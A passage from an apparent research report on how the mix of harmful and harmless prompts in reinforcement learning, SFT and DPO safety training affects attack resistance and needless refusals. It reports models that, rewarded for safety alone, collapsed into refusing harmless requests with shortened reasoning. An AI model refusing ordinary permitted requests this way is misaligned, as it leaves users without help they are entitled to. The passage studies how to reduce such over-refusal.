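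Raising the share of harmful prompts made the model resist more attacks but refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions. It also shortened the model's reasoning. When every prompt was harmful, the reward soon reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Refusing is always safe, so rewarding safety alone doesn't train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Including OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe. This suggests that how closely harmless prompts resemble harmful ones matters in reinforcement learning too.

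The ratio of harmless to harmful prompts in the prompt set may differ from the ratio among the prompts that affect training. Kim and colleagues give a reward of exactly 1 to any correctly formatted response whose harmfulness score is below 0.1, so a harmful prompt has zero reward variance when all eight responses meet that standard. Helpfulness scores are continuous and seldom tie, so harmless prompts supply a growing share of the gradient as the model becomes safer. A pass-or-fail reward for harmless requests could have the opposite effect. If half the prompts are harmless, and 90% of these have zero variance compared with 50% of the harmful ones, harmless prompts make up only 5 of every 30 prompts that affect the model through the reward, or about 17%.

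By contrast, changing the harmful share from 10% to 90% had little effect on the models Kim and colleagues trained by SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, or on those they trained with a variant of DPO that adds an SFT loss on the preferred response. This seems to conflict with *Manacá*'s scan, where SFT was very sensitive to the mixture. One likely reason is that *Manacá* used refusals as the target response to every harmful prompt. DeepSeek-R1's responses include reasoning about each request and sometimes offer safe advice instead of refusing, so they teach the model less of a general habit of refusing.

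Changing the reward, as well as the mixture, can reduce over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) kept harmful and harmless prompts together to prevent a collapse into refusals. On harmful prompts, their model earns one reward for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and another for a safe final answer. They report less over-refusal than with the earlier method.

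### Choosing prompts for preference pairs

None of these experiments varied the share of matched harmless prompts in preference training. The DPO comparison by Kim and colleagues comes closest, and it found that the overall ratio had little effect. The evidence for including matched prompts in preference data therefore comes from SFT and reinforcement learning. Matched prompts could plausibly help in preference training too, because a model trained on preferred refusals only for harmful prompts has the same difficulty distinguishing a prompt's purpose from its wording.

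Selecting prompts by an informativeness score would probably leave out the matched harmless ones. Before safety training, the Llama 3 model in the experiments by Xue and colleagues refused about 17% of harmful test requests and 3.6% of matched harmless ones. If those rates held for every prompt, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of refusal, would be about 0.14 for a harmful request and 0.035 for a harmless one. A selector would therefore choose harmful requests and skip most of their harmless counterparts. But after training on refusals alone, the model refused all the matched harmless requests, so scores from before safety training would have been a poor guide to which prompts to include.

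Even if a matched prompt is selected, its label will seldom concern refusal. At a refusal rate of 3.6%, at most 7% of sampled response pairs contain one answer and one refusal. A developer can add a needless refusal as the rejected response, or sample again once safety training has begun. The model reached a refusal rate of 71.4% with a weight of 0.2 on refusals, and at that rate up to 41% of pairs would contain one answer and one refusal.

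A simple rule would be to add a matched harmless prompt whenever the selector chooses a harmful one, so that the two kinds stay equal in number as the harmful set grows. Quotas for general requests and for particular languages and domains would still be needed, since the paired political prompts had almost no effect on over-refusal elsewhere.
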